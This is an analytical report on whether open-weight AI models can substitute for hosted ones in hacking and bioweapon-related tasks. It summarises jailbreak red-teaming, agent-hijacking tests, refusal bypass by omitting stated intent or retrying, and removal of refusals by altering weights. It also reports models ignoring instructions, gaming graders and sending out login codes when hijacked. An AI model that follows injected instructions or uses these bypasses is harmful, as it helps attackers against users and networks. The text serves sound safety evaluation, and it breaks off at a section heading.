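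The OpenAI model led overall because it did better in the harder scenario, achieving 27 of 31 goals to DeepSeek's 21. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the overall percentages as averages of the two scenarios. If they are simple averages, DeepSeek did slightly better in the easier scenario, by about 78% to 75%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

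### Why some tests show near parity and others a wide gap

The gap between open and closed models depends largely on how much of an attack the model has to carry out. Open models can come very close at finding flaws, but they are further behind at turning flaws into working attacks.

| What the model had to do | Open-weight model | Closed model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in code and confirm them | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | CNA, from Z.ai |
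| Write exploits, with credit for partial success | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | CNA, from Z.ai |
| Develop attacks within two hours | GLM-5.3: 105 tasks | Mythos 5: 181 tasks | CNA, from Z.ai |
| Develop attacks within six hours | GLM-5.3: 130 tasks | Mythos 5: 247 tasks | CNA, from Z.ai |
| Break into one company to reach another | DeepSeek: 21 of 31 goals | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 27 of 31 goals | Mediafax |
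| Complete a multistage attack at least once | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a similar test | The Straits Times |

Nobody has independently verified Z.ai's figures, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate its own model's weakness. Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and checking vulnerabilities than at exploiting them deeply or completing whole operations. GLM-5.2 had shown the same pattern. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities, weeks before CAISI found it far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it stronger on short technical tasks than on multistage attacks or open-ended research.

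Part of the explanation is that small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at 98% of the steps will complete the attack about 52% of the time (0.98³²), while one that succeeds at 95% will complete it only 19% of the time. The difference between the two models would be much clearer in a test of whole attacks than in a test of single steps. In real attacks, though, some steps are much harder than others, and a model can often try again. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11, which looks more like an obstacle it couldn't get past than a run of small errors.

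Limits on time and tokens can also affect the measured gap. In Z.ai's timed test, Mythos 5 completed another 66 tasks when given four more hours, while GLM-5.3 completed only 25 more, so a short test would have understated the gap. But when AISI repeated its small-task comparison with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million per attempt, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

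Comparing models at an equal token limit ignores price, however. AISI estimates that one run of Opus on the simulated network costs $85, which would pay for about 70 runs of V4-Pro. But repetition helps only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro, which did worse than Sonnet 4.5, might fail all 70 times. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and its runs are independent, ten runs would give it a 65% chance of completing the attack at least once, about the same as one run of the best closed models.

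Repeated attempts carry little risk on "The Last Ones" because nobody is defending the network. It has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI also deliberately built in a route through the network, which a real network may not have. In a well-defended company, the first few failures could alert the security team and end the attack, which would favour the more reliable closed models. The tests therefore show that open models can threaten small, neglected networks, but provide little evidence about well-defended ones.

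Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and returns their output. CAISI uses a simple standard scaffold and, on ExploitBench, stops after 300 messages from the model. A specialist could build a better scaffold for a particular model, and CAISI's scores don't measure how much that would improve its results.

Familiarity with the test material can also raise scores. Irregular hid vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that recalling the original code helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original can spot what has changed, which it couldn't do with a company's private software. Closed models also rely on recalled code, so this casts doubt on scores for finding flaws in general and doesn't necessarily favour open models.

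Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month contest in the summer of 2026. Contestants looked for vulnerabilities in live systems belonging to banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. Tenzai's own expertise presumably contributed, so the win doesn't measure what the models could do alone. But it shows that skilled people can get first-rate results when they use open models to find flaws in real systems. Finding flaws is also the part of hacking where benchmarks put open models closest to the frontier.

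## How weak are the safeguards, and what did red-teaming measure?

In January 2025, soon after R1's release, a team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania red-teamed the model, meaning they deliberately attacked it to find its weaknesses. They got it to answer every harmful request in a sample of 50. Later tests of Chinese open-weight models had more varied results. GLM-5.2, for example, refused most questions that included a stated criminal purpose, but it carried out hacking tasks when no such purpose was given. Most of these tests used only prompts, so they show how easily someone without special skills can get harmful help, but not how much help someone could get by altering the weights.

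### The Cisco test of R1

Singer, Karbasi and colleagues drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests. HarmBench's categories range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violation, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. A program searched for a jailbreak for each request. The team set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero so that others could reproduce the answers. Software separated refusals from answers, and people checked the jailbreaks. The whole test cost less than $50.

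The program found a jailbreak for all 50 requests, an attack success rate of 100%. The team counted a success whenever the search found a wording that worked, so the rate doesn't show how many requests R1 would have answered if someone had simply asked. Any affirmative answer counted, whether or not it would have helped a criminal, and help with a copyright violation counted as much as help with a weapon.

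The attack succeeded on all 50 requests, which shows that R1's safeguards were very weak against it, but not that they always failed. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 50 successes in a row is p⁵⁰, which is below 5% when p is less than about 94%, so the test supports a rate of at least 94% on requests like these, with 95% confidence.

OpenAI's o1-preview did far better. The program succeeded against it on 26% of the requests (13 of 50), which is compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 40%. SecurityWeek reports rates from 36% to 96% for the other four models: Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 96% is apparently Llama's. Commenters on Cisco's post noted from its chart that Llama and GPT-4o did little better than R1, and one put ChatGPT's rate at 86%.

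All four of those models are American, so the test gives little support to the idea that weak safeguards are specific to Chinese models. The model with the 96% rate refused two requests, and R1 refused none. If the two models were equally weak, both refusals would fall on the same model about half the time by chance. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, also an open-weight model, six months before R1. People could therefore already download a large model that was easy to jailbreak, although R1 was better at reasoning.

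Singer and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, may have compromised R1's safety. Their results make this doubtful as a general explanation. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason, and o1 resisted the attack best. Llama 3.1 405B, which also did poorly, was not a reasoning model. One commenter offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek put little effort into safety. The test can't show which explanation is right because it didn't include the model DeepSeek started from. Cisco sells a product that adds safeguards to AI models, and its post recommended that businesses buy such protection from third parties.

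### DeepSeek's own evaluation

DeepSeek published a safety evaluation with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper in September 2025. Guo and colleagues rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They acknowledged that jailbreaks could get dangerous content out of R1, that better reasoning could make such content easier to act on, and that further training could undo the model's protections.

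This is closer to Cisco's result than it first appears, because GPT-4o also did badly in Cisco's test. Guo and colleagues gave R1 a much better rating when they combined it with DeepSeek's "risk control system", a set of system-level safeguards that run checks around the model. That rating applies only where DeepSeek or another host runs those checks.

### CAISI's comparison of September 2025

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models on openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, an update to R1, answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models evaluated.

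TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* adds that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through developers' APIs, so the tests did not cover any filters on DeepSeek's website. CAISI also used a common jailbreak, which makes its result a better guide than Cisco's to what an ordinary misuser could achieve, since that person could copy a known prompt without having a program that searches for new ones.

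The American models in the evaluation were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. If the 8% is a simple average over all four, gpt-oss would have answered at most 32% of the requests even if the other three answered none, which is far below 94%. A developer can apparently publish a model's weights and still train it to resist a common jailbreak.

The US government had a stake in these results. The evaluation was part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". But the difference between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by small choices in the set-up. CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 also credited that Chinese model where it did well, which makes a simple bias against Chinese developers less likely.

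### Hijacked agents are a different problem

In the same evaluation, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by reading and sending email. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides such instructions in material the agent will read. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. TechRepublic reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

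This result is different from the jailbreak result, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because 94% is also about 12 times 8%. In a jailbreak, the model helps a user who wants to misuse it, while in a hijacking the user is the victim. A business choosing a model for its email should care a great deal about hijacking. But the substitution argument is about people who want to use a model to do harm, and a model that outsiders can hijack is no more useful to them. It may even be less useful, since a defender could try to plant instructions that divert an attacker's agent.

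CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show that a model can resist hijacking and still help with harmful requests. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on agents, with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Yet it helped with every exploit-writing task that CAISI used to test its safeguards.

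### GLM-5.2 refused stated purposes, not tasks

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for misuse with 30 cyber questions about planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and evading security software. Defenders also deal with many such questions in their normal work, so CAISI gave each one a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, picked for each model as the most effective of 30 public ones. This is a large change from R1-0528, which a common jailbreak defeated almost every time.

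CAISI also measured the relevant detail in the answers by counting keywords specific to each question. The best jailbreak usually reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers. A jailbreak can therefore turn a refusal into an answer that doesn't help the user much. Attack success rates that count only affirmative answers, as Cisco's did, may thus exaggerate the harm.

But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, even without a jailbreak. This result supports a compliance rate of at least 74% on tasks of this type, by the same calculation as for Cisco's test.

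The ExploitBench tasks don't state a criminal purpose. A security researcher testing whether a flaw is serious might give the model the same instructions as a criminal preparing an attack, a difficulty Kapoor and Narayanan described in 2024. GLM-5.2 seems to respond mainly to the stated purpose, so a criminal can avoid refusals by not mentioning the intended crime, which takes no technical skill.

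The result also helps explain GLM-5.2's low hacking score on ExploitBench. If the model never refused, it scored low because it usually couldn't write the exploits.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. These results are more relevant to misuse than the 30 openly malicious questions, because a competent attacker is more likely to give a model a technical task than to state a criminal aim.

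Hackers' reports make GLM-5.2's safeguards look weaker than CAISI's prompt test did. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, a consultancy, said people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. Axios also reported that some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. These accounts appeared about two weeks before CAISI completed its assessment. They don't necessarily contradict it, because forum users may have used different jailbreaks or asked for things GLM-5.2 would have done anyway. Nobody measured their success rate, and hackers may exaggerate, so the forum posts are better evidence that people wanted to bypass the safeguards than of how often they succeeded.

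### Refusals that a second attempt overcame

The UK's AISI said its hacking evaluations of open-weight models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused short tasks, mostly those that involved working out how a compiled program operates, but it did them when AISI repeated them a small number of times. Kimi K3 evidently complied as well, since it completed a whole simulated attack in one of its runs.

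Repeating a request works because a model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse once and accept the next time. If a model refuses a task 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts would produce at least one acceptance about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real attempts may be less independent, because a model may refuse some tasks every time.

A hosted model has the same randomness, but the company has a record of each refused attempt. Twenty refusals for the same hacking task could lead it to investigate or ban the account. Someone who self-hosts a model can repeat a request all day without anyone noticing. A refusal rate measured on single attempts therefore overstates an open-weight model's protection against a patient user, even one who hasn't changed the weights.

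### How Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards

GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that Irregular gave it. Yet according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic found that the model, as released, refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did. Both results can be true if the framing of a request affects whether GLM-5.3 refuses it, as it does with GLM-5.2. The difference between the results also shows that a refusal rate means little without a description of the requests.

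GLM-5.3 stood out because its refusals were easy to bypass. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Tom's Hardware reports that a misleading prompt worked 64% of the time and another technique 92%. All the attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

That comparison shows what a misuser would face with each model, which is what the substitution argument depends on. A Claude user faces both refusal training and the filters that Anthropic runs around its model, while someone who self-hosts GLM-5.3 faces only refusal training. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's refusal training is better than Z.ai's.

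Tom's Hardware connects the publication to Anthropic's calls for regulation and its plans to sell shares. No independent tester is known to have reproduced the 64% and 92% figures. The general finding is easier to believe because AISI and Irregular, which don't sell a competing model, also found that open models would help with attacks.

### Prompt tests give only a lower bound

Tests that use only prompts don't cover everything a misuser with the weights can do, because the misuser can change the weights as well as the prompt.

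Testing a model with prompts can prove that it gives harmful help, but a good score can't prove that it won't. The tester tries only some prompts, and only on the released weights. A misuser who has the weights can try any prompt, including the tester's, and can also modify the weights as far as their resources allow. They can therefore get at least as much harmful help as the tester found.

The difference between the two maximums depends on what refusal training does. Developers usually add it towards the end of training, after the model has learned most of what it knows. It changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Someone who weakens the refusals can therefore recover abilities the model already had, but its skill at the task still limits the harm.

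After Anthropic researchers altered the models' weights, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%, Tom's Hardware reports. Kumari adds that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. This suggests that misusers mostly don't have to choose between a capable model that refuses and a compliant one that is much less useful.

CAISI drew the same distinction in its GLM-5.2 report. It measured misuse through prompts alone, without testing altered models, and therefore described its results as a lower bound. This qualification hardly matters for R1, since prompts already succeeded almost every time. It matters much more for GLM-5.2, whose resistance to public jailbreaks could give a false impression of security.

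### Whom the refusals still stop

The jailbreak rate is still a useful measure of how easily people can misuse a model they can't alter. Someone using the original GLM-5.2 through a website has to get past the model's refusals and any filters the host has added. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without such filters and warned that results might differ through Z.ai's API or other hosts. Users of those services could get help from a model that complies with the first jailbreak they copy, but fail to get it from one that usually resists.

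Help Net Security reports that in one test, Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. This was not a test of misuse, but it suggests that instructions alone would be a poor safeguard. A host that wants to restrict an open model would also need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model following instructions, such as a separate filter or a person checking the logs.

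People who self-host can download a copy that someone else has altered. Tom's Hardware notes that such copies are common on Hugging Face and that people mostly make them for security testing. The original model's jailbreak rate is almost irrelevant to what users of these copies can do.

Computing power is a more lasting obstacle. According to Tom's Hardware, running an altered GLM-5.3 at a usable speed takes an enormous amount of it. An unskilled misuser may therefore have to choose between a strong model on a service that can refuse their requests and a weaker, altered model on their own computer.

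## Does the argument hold for biological weapons?

There is no confirmed biological attack in which investigators could see which AI model, if any, the attacker used. Companies and governments do catch people misusing particular models for hacking, so it is at least possible to ask whether those people switched models. For biological weapons, evidence for or against the substitution argument has to come from tests of which questions models can and will answer, and from experiments on how much they help people in a laboratory.

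The possible harm is also more concentrated. Phishing does damage through many small successes, so a safeguard that stops a few attempts changes little. A single attack with a dangerous pathogen could do more damage than years of phishing, so a refusal that stops one capable person may be worth having even if everyone else it blocks finds a substitute. The same reasoning counts against releasing a dangerous model openly, since one capable user among millions could carry out such an attack.

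### The developers' thresholds

Many large AI companies commit to adding safeguards to a model, or withholding it, if it reaches a stated level of ability. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that nearly all the published policies include such thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) defines OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology as the point where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that enables them to create known biological threats. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with the model. It is counterfactual if they couldn't have got the same help elsewhere, for example from a search engine.

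Companies have often acted without knowing whether a model had crossed the threshold. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted model released in July 2025, as High capability. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible.

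A company that hosts its model can respond to this kind of doubt by adding filters and watching for misuse, while an open-weight developer's main choice is whether to release the model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced that decision in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) discusses whether attackers could fine-tune the larger version until it reached High in biology or hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

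To answer the first question, Wallace and colleagues modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had expertise in machine learning, access to specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They also trained it on biology questions and on using a web browser to answer them. OpenAI did not release the altered model.

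The team then compared it with OpenAI's o3, in a version without refusals, and with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Slightly better than R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
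| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Clearly better than all three | Worse |
| Four outside tests, on average | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser | Similar |

All the results come from Wallace and colleagues. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran the outside tests with them. These tests took place before Kimi K2 and that version of Qwen3 came out. Even after fine-tuning, gpt-oss still scored below the human expert standard for finding errors in protocols.

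Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. This suggests that someone misusing a model could get much of this improvement without the imagined attacker's budget, since many people already know how to remove refusals from open models.

OpenAI had also tried a safeguard that remains when people download the weights. It filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. This reduction apparently made little difference, though a more thorough one might.

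OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High capability level. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

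The team fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what a determined attacker could get from the Chinese models. This strengthens their conclusion about gpt-oss, since fine-tuned versions of its rivals would probably have scored closer to it or passed it. But it also means that OpenAI used the other open models as a baseline without establishing how dangerous they could become. The study doesn't show, for example, that a fine-tuned Kimi K2 would have stayed below High.

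### A baseline that moves with each release

OpenAI's second question would be a poor guide if a developer relied on it alone. Once gpt-oss was available, it became part of the baseline, and the next developer could point to it as OpenAI had pointed to R1-0528 and Kimi K2. Each release could pass the test while open models as a group moved past the threshold, which is the general objection that small steps add up. Wallace and colleagues raise this themselves and say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

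OpenAI's first question tests absolute risk. If fine-tuning had taken gpt-oss to High, the existence of similar open models would not have changed that result. A developer that held to this test would not release a model that reached the threshold, however many other developers had done so.

However, the test constrains only developers who adopt it. In September 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic pointed out in written answers to a US House committee that DeepSeek had published no policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous capabilities (Clark 2025, *Questions for the Record*). If a developer without a threshold releases a model beyond High, OpenAI would have to either withhold a model when an equally capable one is already public or abandon its own limit. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach High if AI capabilities kept improving at a similar pace.

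The substitution argument has the same weakness when a company uses it to justify relaxing a hosted safeguard. It would also have been premature in August 2025, when OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biological capability and had just judged that gpt-oss did not reach that level, even with expert fine-tuning. If both judgements were right, ChatGPT Agent's safeguards were blocking help that gpt-oss could not provide.

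### What DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 would answer

Public concern about DeepSeek and biological weapons began with a February 2025 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025) quotes him as saying that DeepSeek's model was "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing information about such weapons.

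These remarks are about what the model was willing to answer. In the same interview, Amodei told ChinaTalk that a model's power mattered most for security, and that a weak model was not concerning whether or not its weights were public. Clark later said Anthropic's tests had found that the R1 models did not have capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". R1-0528, the May 2025 update, scored about the same on biology as the original.

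Clark also said that Anthropic had tested R1-0528 on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, all of which specialists had rated as concerning. The model refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The Claude models thus answered about half of the questions, although a committee member had suggested that Claude consistently refuses such requests.

R1-0528 must therefore have answered at least nine of the questions that the first Claude model refused and at least eight of those that the second refused. Someone whom Claude refused could have got answers to those questions from a free model. Clark did not say how many of the answers were correct or would have helped anyone.

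CAISI found a similar difference in July 2026, when it asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, as they did with its answers on hacking. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, but those were probably closer to ordinary research than CAISI's questions.

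CAISI tested the American models with their public filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, so the gap between them doesn't measure refusal training alone. Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 had the same limitation. More importantly, CAISI measured whether the models answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were accurate. A detailed but wrong protocol would count as a failure of GLM-5.2's safeguards, even though it might hinder an attacker.

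### The laboratory trial

A correct answer may still not be enough, because laboratory work depends on manual skill and judgement that is hard to put into words. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

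The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 participants could use only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

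The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about three quarters to an increase of about 2.6 times.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, one of the three central tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, they chose a statistical model that combined the tasks, and used it to estimate the effect on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

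The trial was too small to settle whether models give modest help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer participants succeeded. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is much stronger evidence against the idea that models in mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent virologists, since 73 of the 77 people with access to them did not complete the central tasks.

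The result also shows that written tests are poor predictors of practical help. The AI group could use o3, among other models. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve problems in laboratory work, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Access to a model that beat most experts on this test did not measurably increase the number of novices who finished.

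Part of the reason may be that novices didn't know what to ask or couldn't recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Stronger models or users with more practice could do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

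The result weakens both sides of the argument about open models as it applied to novices in mid-2025. If the best hosted models gave novices little help even with their classifiers off, the classifiers were probably preventing little harm of this kind, regardless of which models could be downloaded, and open models of similar or lower ability were probably adding little danger.

That conclusion may not hold in 2026. The newest model in the trial was Claude Opus 4.1, which participants had for only the last few days. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after the trial ended, so people can now download a model that is probably stronger than any in the trial. The trial also didn't cover trained biologists, who would be better able to notice a model's mistakes and ask useful follow-up questions.

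### Hosted and open models in 2026

The leading hosted models have continued to improve on written tests. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological filters off. The later version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded, and outperformed every human expert who had taken it. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously beaten all the experts.

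Progress was less steady elsewhere. On a test of very rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, below GPT-5.4's 57.2%, though GPT-5.4's score excludes the questions it refused. SecureBio's experts also spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions. They found that GPT-5.5 usually kept to general concepts when a question became dangerous. But they also found that presenting a request as benign sometimes weakened its refusals, and that some refusals still contained part of the answer.

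SecureBio thought this behaviour would probably limit the help novices got, but that experienced people might still benefit from advice on research directions and biological design tools. If so, an open model without refusals would make more difference to novices, because experts can already get useful help from the hosted model. But novices are also less likely to be able to run a large model privately or turn its answers into working experiments.

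It is harder to judge how well the Chinese models would serve as substitutes, because there is less public evidence about their ability than about their willingness to answer. CAISI measured GLM-5.2's skill at hacking but not at dangerous biology. The closest measure in its report is a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology from FrontierScience, a public test. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, GPT-5.5 79.0%, Opus 4.8 79.5% and Mythos Preview 83.0%. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so GLM-5.2's gaps with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could be due to chance. Olympiad problems have clear answers and involve no laboratory work, so they are a weak guide to the skills that matter here.

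LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* offers somewhat more direct evidence. It reports that Kimi K3 performed at about the level of Opus 4.6 on nearly all of the company's tests of drug research and molecular data analysis. The model also spent much of its reasoning guessing what a "grader" wanted, even when there was none, so its scores may overstate how useful it would be to a scientist.

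Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes. If K3 matched it on weapons-related work too, such a programme could download roughly the same help and remove the refusals. But LatchBio tested ordinary biomedical research, and skill at analysing drug data doesn't establish skill at making a weapon. To show that open models can substitute for hosted ones in biology, researchers would need to test K3 or a similar open model, with its refusals removed, on the same dangerous tasks as the hosted models, preferably with people carrying out the work in a laboratory.

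## How much harm does a refusal prevent when an open alternative exists?

A refusal prevents the harm that someone would have done with the hosted model, minus the harm they do with a substitute. Nobody has measured this difference directly, but a short formula shows which facts it depends on. The hacking tests supply two of its five inputs. The formula is an illustration and doesn't come from a published study.

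### The formula

Consider one attempt to misuse a hosted model. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe what can happen:

- s is the share of misusers whom the refusal stops.
- h is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the hosted model if the model doesn't refuse.
- d is the chance that the company's monitoring stops a user whom the model didn't refuse.
- q is the share of refused users who switch to an open model.
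- o is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the open model.

If the hosted model never refuses, an attempt succeeds when the model can do the task and monitoring misses the user, which has probability h(1 − d). If the model does refuse, a share 1 − s of misusers get past the refusal and succeed at the same rate as before. The remaining share s must switch or give up, and they succeed with probability q × o. Subtracting the harm with refusals from the harm without them gives

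harm prevented per attempt = s × [h(1 − d) − q × o].

A result of 0.2 means one fewer successful attack for every five attempts. The substitution argument is that q × o is nearly as large as h(1 − d). Because s multiplies the whole expression, a refusal that everyone can bypass prevents no attacks, even if no open models exist.

The formula treats every successful attack as equally damaging. It also assumes that a user caught by monitoring gives up for good, and this assumption matters a great deal.

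### A network attack

The joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI provide values for h and o. The best closed models completed the simulated attack on "The Last Ones" in six or seven of ten runs, and Kimi K3 completed it in one, so h is about 0.65 and o is about 0.1. The closed models had their safeguards off, as the definition of h requires. The other three values are assumptions: the refusal stops 90% of misusers (s = 0.9), monitoring stops 30% of the rest (d = 0.3), and everyone who is refused switches (q = 1). The last assumption favors the substitution argument as much as possible.

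Without refusals, 100 attempts would produce about 46 successful attacks (0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455 per attempt). With refusals, the ten attempts that get past them produce four or five successful attacks, and the 90 that move to Kimi K3 produce nine. Refusals therefore prevent about 0.32 successful attacks per attempt (0.9 × (0.455 − 0.1)), even though everyone who is refused switches to Kimi K3.

This result is sensitive to its inputs:

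| Change to the network example | Harm prevented per attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Half of refused users switch, instead of all | 0.36 |
| Kimi K3's true success rate is 45%, instead of 10% | Under 0.01 |
| Every misuser makes ten runs, instead of one | 0.04 |
| Monitoring stops 80% of users, instead of 30% | 0.03 |
| The refusal stops 1% of misusers, instead of 90% | Under 0.01 |

Kimi K3's true success rate is unlikely to be as high as 45%, but one success in ten runs doesn't rule that out. The row for ten runs is more troubling, because Kimi K3 then has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, while the best closed models are nearly certain to. The single-run result is more relevant on a defended network, where a failed run may alert the staff.

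Switching matters less for tasks that the open model can't do at all. Kimi K3 wrote no complete browser exploits in 41 tasks, while the leading closed models wrote 20 on average. Under the same assumptions about refusals and monitoring, refusing such a task prevents about 0.31 successes per attempt, regardless of how many users switch.

### A task both models do equally well

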